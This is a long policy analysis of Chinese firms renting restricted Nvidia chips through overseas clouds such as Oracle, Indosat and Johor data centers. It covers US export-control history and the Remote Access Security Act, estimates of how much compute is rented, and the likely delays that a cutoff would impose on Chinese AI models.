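The largest single rental on record was Tencent's lease of about 100,000 advanced chips from Oracle, in several data centers in Southeast Asia. The *Financial Times* reported on September 30, 2026 that Tencent had agreed to the five-year lease earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *China's Tencent leases 100,000 chips from US tech firm Oracle* (2026) gives an estimated price of $7 billion, about 30% of it upfront. On November 4 the same newspaper reported that Oracle had canceled the lease, which had lasted only a few months.

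Everything known about the deal comes from people who spoke to the *Financial Times*. Reuters could not immediately verify either report, and neither company confirmed the lease. It is not known which chips the lease covers, since Oracle rents out both Nvidia and AMD hardware.

Oracle's price works out to about $1.60 per chip per hour, a third less than the $2.35 that the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in August for an H100 on a one-year contract. Over five years, Tencent would have paid $70,000 per chip, including power and the building. Blackwell racks alone cost about $43,000 per chip in the Indonesian deal and $69,000 in Aolani's plan. Older or cheaper chips would therefore fit Oracle's price better, but a large customer on a long lease also gets a discount.

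Oracle canceled the deal after US officials raised concerns, according to two people cited in The Straits Times' *Oracle scraps US$7 billion deal to lease chips to Tencent, FT Says* (2026). Business Standard's *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026) reports that senior officials in Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had also visited Tencent and asked it to support Chinese chips. So both governments disliked the deal. The US government had not yet announced the rule on remote access, and it apparently stopped the deal by talking to Oracle, an American company with many other reasons to stay on good terms with it. The US government would have had less of that kind of influence over Indosat.

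### How the contracts work

In a typical deal, a non-Chinese cloud company buys the machines from a server maker and keeps legal title to them while the Chinese tenant uses them. The deal in Japan also included an intermediary, NauNau, between the cloud company and the tenant.

Companies that rent out chips often find customers before buying the hardware. Indosat had found a customer, INF Tech, before it bought the racks. Adam Ooi, a director at a Malaysian family office, told the *Journal* about putting $5 million into a fund that secured customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a Malaysian data center. The fund's managers had persuaded Ooi that they should "move fast before the rules tighten up."

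This order suits lenders because a young cloud company has few assets besides the chips, which lose value quickly, so a bank mostly depends on the tenant's promise to pay. Lending to data center companies in Asia and the Pacific grew from almost nothing in 2023 to more than $49 billion in total by November 2026, according to Bloomberg. Loans for the chips themselves are newer and riskier, and private funds were the most eager to make them. After the November rule, at least one fund declined to join a $300 million loan to GMI Cloud for chips in Thailand that Tencent was going to use.

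Tan says the usual contract runs five to seven years. By late 2026, demand for capacity abroad had raised prices, lengthened leases and increased upfront payments, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is ORCL Stock Jumping Over 2.5% In Overnight Trading?*, which relays the *Financial Times*. Oracle's 30% upfront charge would have cost Tencent $21,000 per chip.

A lease of this kind is economically close to buying the server in installments. Five years is most of an AI server's working life, and by the end the tenant has paid for much of the machine. The tenant gets nearly everything an owner would except the title and the freedom to move the machine.

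### Why most of these rentals were treated as lawful

Until November 2026, export controls depended on who legally owned the chips. Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Japan were not on the list of destinations that needed a license, and buyers such as Indosat and Datasection were not headquartered in China. No one sent a controlled item to a Chinese company. The buyers rented out the chips as a service, which was not an export under BIS's 2009 reasoning.

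The rentals were also commonly seen as legal at the time. Lawyers called the INF Tech rental completely legal, according to Tom's Hardware. Tan wrote in May 2026 that Chinese companies could lawfully rent even from data centers inside the United States. Nvidia defended the rentals to Tencent and ByteDance by saying that the export rules allow such clouds "by design." Thea Kendler, who ran export controls under President Biden, told the *Journal* that Chinese remote access had been a constant concern. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule could have restricted this access, but the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

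But when the administration dropped the rule, it also warned American companies to take steps to keep customers from training Chinese AI models on US chips. The warning was only guidance, and the rentals continued. It was also unclear whether the 2023 headquarters test, which covered chips "for an entity" based in China, applied to chips bought to be rented out. If a company buys racks because a Shanghai start-up has agreed to rent them, the racks are arguably for the start-up. If BIS's later reading of the test is right, some of these deals needed a license from the beginning and the agency let them proceed without one.

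Some participants behaved as if they doubted that the rental was legal. The developer in the hard drive case set up a Malaysian company to avoid attention, and its engineers split the drives among four suitcases so that customs officers would not become suspicious. This secrecy does not make the rental illegal, because even if it was legal, the data center could have lost its supply of chips as a result of Nvidia's checks.

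In early November 2026, Nvidia tightened its terms by telling its cloud customers that they had to sell at least 51% of their capacity to non-Chinese companies, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized by Infobae. A cloud company that rents most of its capacity to one Chinese company could not meet that condition.

### The allegation about Moonshot and Thailand

In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the company said could compete with the leading American models. On July 22 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of building it partly by distillation from Anthropic's Fable model. He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, part of the Blackwell family, and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Reuters,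 in The Standard, *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*).

This statement is weaker than the version that spread afterwards. The quoted words include "likely" and do not mention Kimi K3, but later accounts, such as Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*, tied the Thai servers to that model.

It is also unclear whether Kratsios was describing a purchase or a rental. According to Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, Moonshot acquired GB300 servers and separately gained access to similar hardware in Thailand. The difference matters legally because Moonshot would have needed a license to own the servers, even in Thailand, whereas renting them from a Thai company would have closely resembled INF Tech's arrangement in Indonesia.

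Moonshot had not responded publicly by July 23. A few days later, it rejected the distillation claim and credited the model's improvement to changes in its architecture, according to The Insider's *Китайские власти пообещали ответные меры на угрозы США наказать разработчиков Kimi K3*, a Russian summary of Reuters' reporting. The reply did not address the allegation about servers in Thailand.

At the end of July, Bloomberg's sources said that Moonshot got a large part of the computing power for its Kimi models from a cluster of about 20,000 older Nvidia chips supplied by Alibaba, and that it got access to Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia. Rambler's *Moonshot получила доступ к кластеру из 20 тысяч чипов Nvidia* reports that Alibaba called the claim that it had supplied H200s unfounded. The sources' account makes it more believable that Moonshot made some use of Blackwells in Thailand,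 but it also suggests that the company may have done much of the work on Kimi K3 elsewhere.

In November Bloomberg found documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). If the documents are genuine, someone probably smuggled the chips into China, and Moonshot was renting restricted chips there while other companies rented them in Malaysia.

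The US government was planning a rule on remote access before the facts about Thailand were clear. By August, The Information was reporting that Kimi K3 was one of the main reasons for the rule.

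## How much rented computing power China uses and what losing it would cost

Nobody publishes a count of the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. When ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese customers, none would say. Most estimates from 2026 are around a million H100-equivalents, but they are not fully independent because analysts have had to rely on many of the same news reports.

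### How analysts arrive at a total

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip designers sold from 2022 through 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips leaves 16 million. Cloud companies have set aside about 5 million of those for American frontier developers, which leaves 11 million, and sorting through Nvidia's smaller customers reduces the figure to 9 million. That is everything on the open market, so China could be renting 9 million only if nobody else rented anything.

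The lower figure comes from rentals that journalists have reported, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it if the reports are accurate. But journalists miss some rentals and also report projects that are still mostly plans, as Aolani's cluster for ByteDance was.

In April 2026, ChinaTalk tried to account for the missing rentals with a Monte Carlo simulation. Its author gave each known or suspected cluster a range of possible sizes, then repeatedly drew a random size for each cluster and added them up. INF Tech's cluster got a narrow range because its chip count is known. A cluster in Malaysia that ByteDance uses through Oracle got a wide range and was the biggest source of uncertainty. The author then multiplied the total to account for clusters that nobody has found, but there is little evidence for the size of that multiplier, as with the detection rate in the smuggling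 estimates. The resulting median was 1.03 million, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

ChinaTalk also published a check by a second author, who started from the workload of Chinese AI systems. Chatbots, business services, recommendation systems and similar services would need about 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. If deployed chips run 55% of the time, that takes 431,000 of them, and training needs another 128,000. The author divided the total by 20%, the assumed share of China's whole fleet in use at any moment, and got 2.8 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly what the first author had found by counting chips.

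This match is not very reassuring, because assuming 10% would have given 5.6 million and assuming 30% would have given 1.9 million. The calculation also seems to allow for idle chips twice, with the 55% and again with the 20%. Dividing only the running chips by 20% gives about 1.4 million. The method doesn't produce a separate figure for rentals.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated China's computing power in 2026 at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and about 1 million rented through foreign cloud services, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian summary of reporting by the *South China Morning Post*. By the end of 2027, it expected rentals to reach 2.8 million out of 8.8 million, which would raise their share from about 22% to about 32%. The institute used the forecast to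 argue for tighter limits on cloud access.

In November 2026, ChinaTalk published a new model and used it to estimate China's rentals at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk also counted the capacity that Epoch AI tracks at individual data centers in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. Sites there with probable Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October. Three Johor sites, two belonging to DayOne and one to Bridge Data Centres, hold roughly 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Most of the rest is at Oracle's site in Batam.

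Tracking buildings shows where the chips are much more reliably than who uses them. DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from an unnamed company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance, but the other tenants are less clear. The count still helps check the earlier estimates. If Chinese companies were renting 1.2 million in November and had added 700,000 of those during the year, they started the year with only about 500,000. ChinaTalk's April figure then looks too high, unless it included clusters still under construction, and King's 670,000 in May looks about right.

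| Estimate | Method | Rented compute (H100-equivalents) | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Simulation of known clusters, scaled up for unknown ones | 1.03 million | 37% |
| King, lower bound, May 2026 | Reported rentals | 670,000 | Not given |
| King, upper bound, May 2026 | Subtraction from world sales | 9 million | Not given |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | Sum of all sources of compute | About 1 million | About 22% |
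| Institute for Progress, end of 2027 | Forecast | 2.8 million | About 32% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | New model of China's compute | About 1.2 million | About 20% |

All these estimates are probably weakest on rentals inside the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks that Chinese companies probably rent computing power there, but that they prefer third countries because the US government can more easily gather intelligence at home.

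### Choosing the denominator

ChinaTalk's estimate of the share of Chinese companies' computing power that is rented fell from over a third in April to about a fifth in November. Its estimate of the rented amount rose, but its estimate of the total rose faster. If the 1.2 million H100-equivalents rented in November were a fifth of the total, Chinese companies had about 6 million altogether, more than twice the April figure. Some of that increase came from new chips and some from a new way of counting.

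ChinaTalk also gives a second share. Rented chips tend to be in much larger clusters than domestic ones, so they make up about a third of the compute that China can use to train its most advanced models. That implies 3.6 million usable H100-equivalents. The same 1.2 million rented chips therefore give four different percentages:

| Compute counted | Total, including rentals | Rentals as a share of the total | What rentals add to the rest |
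|---|---|---|---|
| All Chinese compute | 6 million | 20% | 25% |
| Compute usable for frontier training | 3.6 million | 33% | 50% |

King's headline figure is higher still, with rentals possibly boosting China's compute by over 60%, although King's lower bound is only 670,000. The percentage is high because the base is small, at about 1.1 million. That base is close to Epoch AI's estimate of what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, which omits smuggled chips.

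Rented computing power as a share of the frontier-usable total is the better measure for judging whether a limit on rentals would slow frontier training. Latency, the time data takes to travel, matters mainly between the chips in a cluster and hardly at all between the cluster and Beijing. This weakens the case ChinaTalk made in April, when it cited latency as a reason to doubt that rented chips suited large training runs.

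### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

In November 2026 UnemploymentLabs, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published technical evidence from Chinese developers' models that the developers use Blackwell chips.

Before training, a developer fills the model's parameters with random numbers. The chip divides this job among its cores, each using a formula that always produces the same numbers from the same starting value. The resulting pattern depends on how many cores shared the work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, Nvidia's Hopper chips, the H100's generation, have 132 cores, while Blackwell chips have 148 or 152 depending on the version. Training adjusts the parameters but leaves traces of the original numbers. The researchers regenerated the random numbers for different starting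 values and core counts, and looked for the combination that matched the published parameters. The match disappeared when they changed the core count.

In a test on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, the method gave the right answer every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise*. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026 matched Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper chips.

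A chip leaves the same pattern whether it is in Johor or Shanghai, so the method cannot distinguish renting from smuggling. A developer could also generate the starting numbers on one chip and train on others. According to the report, as quoted in The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, the match "supports, without proving" that the models were trained on Blackwells. Specially configured AMD chips could in principle leave the same pattern, though the researchers ruled this out for one of DeepSeek's models and thought it very unlikely for the others.

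Moonshot's Kimi K3 matches the 152-core version, the GB200 or GB300. The White House had alleged that Moonshot used GB300s in Thailand, whereas the disputed rental documents from inside China describe B300s, which have 148 cores. The match slightly favors the Thai account, though Moonshot could have obtained GB300s somewhere else.

The researchers also estimated that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each needed thousands of Blackwells for two to three months. They estimated that some of these clusters cost $200 million to $300 million, or roughly 3,000 to 4,300 chips at about $70,000 each. They have little confidence in these numbers, but even 4,300 chips is only about 11,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented pool. So most rented compute probably goes to experiments, abandoned runs and serving users, and a developer that lost nearly all of it might still gather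 enough for one final training run.

### How many months a cutoff would cost

ChinaTalk's November model measures the effect of the US remote access rule in months of compute delay, meaning how much later Chinese companies reach a given amount of compute because of the rule. The model counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, including rented ones.

The model's most important input is the rule's effective reach, the share of rented compute that it stops. This depends on how much compute the rule legally covers, how many licenses BIS approves and how much compute is still rented through intermediaries. Uncertainty about reach accounts for about half the spread in the results. Each additional 10 percentage points of rentals that the rule stops adds a little over a month to the delay by the end of 2028.

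If the rule covers 95% of rentals, BIS licenses a fifth of those, and a quarter of the remainder continues through front companies, the rule stops 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 57%, of rentals, and the delay is a little over six months. These inputs are only illustrative, though ChinaTalk thinks the legal coverage is nearly complete. However, the rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems, and ByteDance, probably the largest tenant in Johor, runs one of the world's biggest. If BIS interprets that exemption broadly, the rule could cover a far smaller share of rentals.

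At the same rate, stopping every rental would set China back about a year. The Institute for Progress's forecast provides a rough check. Without rentals, China would have 3.6 million H100-equivalents instead of 4.6 million in 2026, and 6 million instead of 8.8 million at the end of 2027. China's other compute grows by about two-thirds a year in that forecast, so it would take about six months to close the first gap and nine months to close the second. The delay lengthens because rentals grow faster than the other compute, and a year's delay by the end of 2028 fits that trend. This check assumes that Chinese companies do nothing to replace what they lose, so the delays are roughly upper limits.

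Losing rented compute would set Chinese models back by less than a year, because a developer that is following others can use published methods, train on the leaders' outputs (distillation) or steal a model's parameters, all of which take less compute than getting there first. The United States has roughly 16 times as much compute for training AI as China, but Epoch AI has found that Chinese models trail by only seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), the Institute for Progress calculated that a 16-fold advantage would by itself imply a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes about half of that gap.

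Based on those numbers, the effect on capability could be small. A sixteen-fold American advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds about three months to the American lead. If China lost a third of its frontier-usable compute, the ratio would rise from 16 to 24, a little over half a doubling. That would add about two months to the lead before accounting for distillation, and perhaps one month after. These estimates are crude, because nobody knows whether the relationship is that regular, and distillation may be getting harder. They also leave out deployment, since even a developer with a stolen or distilled model needs a lot of compute to serve it to millions of users.

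### What the developers report

Some companies also depend on rentals more than the national average. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on overseas data centers.

Moonshot rents the compute for its training and prefers overseas providers. It has released a major model about every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report, cites one anonymous person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said the company would expect a year or more between major releases if it lost all its overseas compute. The same person thought Kimi K4 could in that case slip to around the middle of 2027,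 about half a year later than Moonshot's usual schedule would suggest.

Moonshot, however, has reportedly already scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwells in Indonesia and stepped up its efforts to rent in Europe. Its talks there covered clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwells for inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, and under one proposal Moonshot would have paid 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer. The US rule applies in Europe too, and clusters of that size are far above its threshold.

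Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, is a weaker example than the headlines suggest. It missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. The rule took effect only on November 19, so it is unlikely to have caused the original delay, which one of Reuters' sources partly blamed on American companies' safeguards against distillation. The rule could, however, push the release from the end of the year into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5.

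Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that safeguards against distillation mainly affect post-training, which refines a model for specific tasks and produces the intermediate releases. Limits on rented compute take longer to show because they mainly affect pretraining, the long initial run behind a new flagship model. If Chan is right, most of the rule's effect would appear in models due in 2027, and the delays of late 2026 are poor evidence of whether the rule is working.

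Chinese developers were short of compute well before the rule. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions soon after releasing Kimi K3 in July and limited usage again in October. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said that research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly for lack of computing capacity, according to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a *Wall Street Journal* report published by Hindustan Times. In mid-November DeepSeek restricted its chatbot to free up more compute for training. These companies apparently have no spare capacity to absorb the loss of some rentals.

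Larger companies are changing their budgets. Tencent had planned to spend at least $4.2 billion on Nvidia chips in 2027 and is considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware to Chinese suppliers, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times. Alibaba had planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware overseas and is also moving part of its budget, much of it to its own chip division. ByteDance plans to spend more on chips of its own design. All three are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule before they settle the amounts.

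Even with the money, Chinese companies may not be able to buy enough chips to replace the computing power they rent. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese suppliers were on course to deliver up to 3.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a million of them made abroad, while demand was well over 5 million. TSMC has since suspended some orders for advanced chips from Chinese designers. Smuggled chips are an expensive alternative. A rack of B300s that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China in October.

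Chinese companies can soften the loss of rented computing power by choosing which work to move to domestic chips. Epoch AI concluded in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* that Chinese developers already use domestic chips fairly often for inference but rarely to pretrain large models. A company that moves its chatbot to Huawei hardware can keep its remaining Nvidia chips for training. DeepSeek is going further and training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips. If that works, losing rented Nvidia chips will matter less to every developer that can get enough Huawei chips.

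## US attempts to regulate cloud access before November 2026

Chinese companies rented restricted chips under a legal position that BIS took in 2009, when hardly anyone rented computing power to train AI. Between January 2024 and May 2026 the US government tried four times to change that position or work around it, and the rentals continued throughout.

### The advisory opinions

In October 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether export controls applied to renting out computing capacity. Its customers stored data or ran programs on a shifting group of machines, and the company could not see what they were running. BIS (2009) replied the following January that the service was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

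The EAR govern the shipment or transmission of commodities, software and technology, and BIS reasoned that a provider of computing capacity sends its customer none of these. If the customer downloads sensitive results, the provider is still not the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit of the transfer. A foreign customer could not be the exporter either, because the EAR reserve that term for persons in the United States, so a foreign customer's download from an American cloud had no exporter. Since the service was unregulated, the provider did not have to ask about anyone's nationality.

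BIS left some limits in place. Sending a customer nonpublic software or manuals could count as an export, and Treasury sanctions might require a separate license. Americans also could not knowingly help with missiles in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere, even by supplying a service. "Knowingly" included being aware of a high probability that they were helping, but a provider that cannot see the programs its customers run will rarely be aware of that.

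BIS had restricted remote use of computers before. Exporters could ship some powerful computers abroad without an individual license, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not access them, "either physically or computationally." In the 2009 opinion, BIS decided that this condition did not apply to clouds where nobody could tell which machine a given user was on. That reasoning fits badly when one tenant leases 32 identifiable racks of Nvidia chips for years. BIS had also warned that different facts might bring different obligations, so it had some room to reach a different conclusion about AI clusters.

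BIS extended this reasoning in two more opinions. In one, issued in January 2011, it considered a cloud provider whose foreign IT staff might see controlled technology that customers had stored. US rules treat showing such technology to a foreigner as a "deemed export", but BIS concluded that the provider was not an exporter and so could not be a deemed exporter. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that a deemed exporter is by definition someone who has not exported anything in the ordinary sense. The objection seems right, though it had little bearing on chips.

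The third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), matters more for AI because it covers foreigners who use software on an American server without downloading it. The bureau found that no software is exported, even when the user is a foreign government, because users only send in data and get processed data back. A person who queries an AI model over the internet does much the same thing.

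Latham & Watkins point out that the opinions answered particular questions from providers and were never meant as a full set of rules for the cloud. In practice they served as one, and the 2014 opinion let online software companies grow without treating each customer as a possible export. Under a 2016 rule on encrypted data, someone who stores controlled technology abroad in encrypted form exports it only if they give a foreigner the means to read it, such as a password. Giving a foreigner the password to controlled blueprints could therefore be an export, even though giving them a login to a supercomputer was not.

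In 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still listed all three opinions on its *Advisory Opinions* page, though it could have withdrawn them as AI chips became more important.

### The 2024 proposal to identify cloud customers

The US first tried to find out who was renting American computing power because foreign hackers were renting servers from US companies, often through resellers that kept poor records, and moving on before investigators could get a court order. On January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI extended this effort to resellers and large training runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combined the two orders in a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*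 (2024).

Every US provider of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) would have needed a customer identification program. The provider would have collected each customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to access the account. It would also have verified the identity of foreign customers and of any individual who had substantial control over them or owned at least 25% of them. If five founders each owned 20% of a foreign customer, the provider would have had to work out which of them had substantial control. Providers could have designed their own checks, as long as these gave them a reasonable belief about who the customer was.

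Providers would also have had to hold their foreign resellers to the same standard. If evidence emerged that a reseller was failing to check its customers, the provider would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

The AI provision would require US providers to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign person used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks, for example by finding software vulnerabilities. The report would identify the customer. BIS left the technical threshold to later rules and suggested it might be an amount of compute. Foreign resellers would report to their US supplier, which would pass the reports on.

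All this would have produced information without stopping the provider from serving the customer. To cut anyone off, the Secretary of Commerce would have had to use one of two "special measures", which could bar accounts for a named foreign person or for people in a whole country. Both required evidence of malicious cyber activity, which would not have included training a competitive chatbot in Beijing.

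The proposal also applied to American companies wherever their customers were, but BIS stated that a US provider's foreign subsidiary was not a US provider. Indosat in Indonesia, Datasection in Japan and Aolani in Singapore were therefore not covered unless they resold an American cloud service. Even a lease like Tencent's with Oracle might not have been covered if a foreign subsidiary of Oracle had signed it. BIS could have learned a good deal about Chinese use of data centers in the United States, but most known rentals were elsewhere.

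When BIS first asked for comments in 2021, some companies warned that foreign customers would move to foreign clouds, and others doubted that identity checks would stop competent hackers.

BIS did not finalize the rule before Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's AI order, which was the basis for the training reports. The revocation did not affect Trump's 2021 order, so BIS could still have finalized the identity-check requirement.

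### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule to control where the world's AI chips went. The rule put countries into three tiers (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, *Silent Saboteurs*, 2025). Eighteen close partners, including Japan, could keep buying chips freely. China and other arms-embargoed countries stayed under an effective ban. The rule capped purchases by all other countries, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia.

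The cap for each country was 790 million in aggregate total processing performance (TPP) from 2025 through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. A country could get up to twice as much by aligning its export controls with US controls.

Chips held by approved companies did not count against the cap. American cloud companies and other companies from top-tier countries could apply for approval to build anywhere in the middle tier if they kept at least 75% of their advanced chips in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company from the middle tier could apply for a separate allowance in each country, starting at about 40,000 H100-equivalents and rising to 320,000 in 2027.

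An exception for small orders also let each buyer get up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license, and these chips didn't count toward the country's cap. The exception spared universities and small companies a lot of paperwork, but smugglers could have exploited it by setting up front companies, ten of which could together have bought 17,000 H100s a year.

The rentals that journalists later uncovered show how the caps might have worked. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia were equivalent to about 5,750 H100s, more than three times the limit for small orders and a little over a tenth of Indonesia's cap. Aolani's planned cluster in Malaysia, equivalent to about 90,000 H100s, would have been nearly twice that country's cap. Aolani could have built it only with a special approval from BIS, or by using almost all of Malaysia's cap after Malaysia had doubled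 it. The Blackwells near Osaka that Tencent reportedly uses would have faced no cap, because Japan was in the top tier.

The country caps would have limited Chinese rentals in Southeast Asia by reducing the number of chips available to rent. They were a crude tool, since a Malaysian hospital and a Chinese AI developer would have drawn on the same allowance.

The rule also required a license to export the parameters of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. In principle, this could have stopped a cloud customer from transferring a model it had trained on rented machines to its own country. But few models were trained with that much computation, and Chinese developers usually publish their models' parameters, which exempted those models from the requirement.

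Companies were supposed to comply from May 15, 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman praised the decision as a correction of overly broad controls. Goujon and colleagues had expected heavy revisions because the caps ignored market demand, split the European Union's single market between tiers and could soon become obsolete. The last worry was well founded, since sites in Johor and Batam with probable Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten months of 2026, or 14 times one country's basic cap for three years.

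### The guidance of 2025 and 2026

When it dropped the Diffusion Rule, BIS issued guidance on training AI models for Chinese companies. According to Baker McKenzie, an international law firm, BIS warned that giving access to advanced chips for training could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and other arms-embargoed countries, and so could require a license.

The legal basis for the guidance was end-use controls, which can apply even when an item or service would otherwise need no license. The 2009 opinion had preserved one of them, the ban on knowingly helping with certain weapons. Regulators therefore only had to remind providers that some customers' purposes were prohibited, without declaring that renting out chips was an export.

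That was also its weakness, because a Malaysian cloud company that rents chips to ByteDance knows that ByteDance will train a model but does not normally know that the model will serve Chinese military intelligence. A cautious company might still turn ByteDance away, but others could point to its many commercial uses for a model and carry on. Over a year later, in July 2026, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, still advised that US export controls did not generally stop data centers from selling remote access to customers who could not buy the chips. It did warn that US persons who supported certain activities might need a license.

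BIS issued further guidance on May 31, 2026, this time about the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It restated the headquarters test, under which exporters need a license to send advanced chips to these subsidiaries wherever they operate. China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of abusing export controls. But Liu (2026) reported in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that trade lawyers saw little new in the guidance, because the test dated from 2023.

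After the guidance, sellers could no longer use having overlooked the test as an excuse. But the stated requirement still applied to exporting chips to a Chinese-controlled company, whereas Aolani, a Singaporean company, was going to buy the chips itself and rent them to ByteDance.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Many in Congress concluded that BIS needed a new power. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, argued that controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The House first passed a Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but the bill stalled in the Senate. Lawler reintroduced it in April 2025 as H.R. 2683. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. Senators Dave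 McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced their own version, S. 3519, in December 2025.

The House bill adds "remote access" to the activities covered by the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind the EAR, which already covers exports, reexports and transfers within a country. BIS could then require licenses for remote access and punish violations. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Lawler, 2026), offered for the annual defense bill, repeatedly pairs remote access with "the provision thereof", so BIS could pursue either the customer or the cloud company. This would solve the problem that neither was an exporter under the 2009 opinion.

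The House definition applies only if a foreign person uses a network to reach an item under US export jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's location. The access must be "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent," and the Secretary of Commerce must determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

The last condition is awkwardly drafted because, read literally, it describes the customer's state of mind, although BIS would mostly be dealing with the provider. BIS would probably have to specify in its regulations how far a provider must investigate a customer that turns out to be a front. The bill does not change the standard of proof for criminal cases.

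Passing the bill would not by itself stop any rental. BIS would first have to decide which items, customers and countries to cover, and tell Congress about the risk, the method and the economic effects. It would not need Congress's approval.

The Senate bill would give BIS less power than the House bill. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy think tank, compares the scope of the two bills. According to PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking service, the Senate version would expire after ten years.

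| | House bill, H.R. 2683 | Senate bill, S. 3519 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Any foreign person | The governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, entities located or headquartered there, and persons under their jurisdiction. Hong Kong and Macau count too. |
| Which items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List, which sets out controlled goods, software and technology by technical specification |
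| Which services | Any network connection, apparently including finished software | IaaS only |
| Duration | No end date | Ten years |

The House bill covers a very wide range of people. A Canadian hospital that uses an American server, for example, is a foreign person accessing an item under US jurisdiction. Only the requirement that the Secretary find a serious risk, and whatever regulations BIS wrote afterwards, would keep the hospital outside the bill's controls.

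The Senate bill avoids this by naming the countries, but its definition, as IAPS summarizes it, has no explicit test of who ultimately owns a company, so it may miss some important customers. The Chinese developer whose engineers carried hard drives to Malaysia had rented first through a Singapore subsidiary and then through a company in Kuala Lumpur. Neither company was in China, so BIS would have to show that the parent was the real user or that the local company was under Chinese jurisdiction. The EAR's existing headquarters test addresses such cases more directly.

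On items, the difference matters less for compute. Advanced AI chips are on the Commerce Control List, so both bills cover them.

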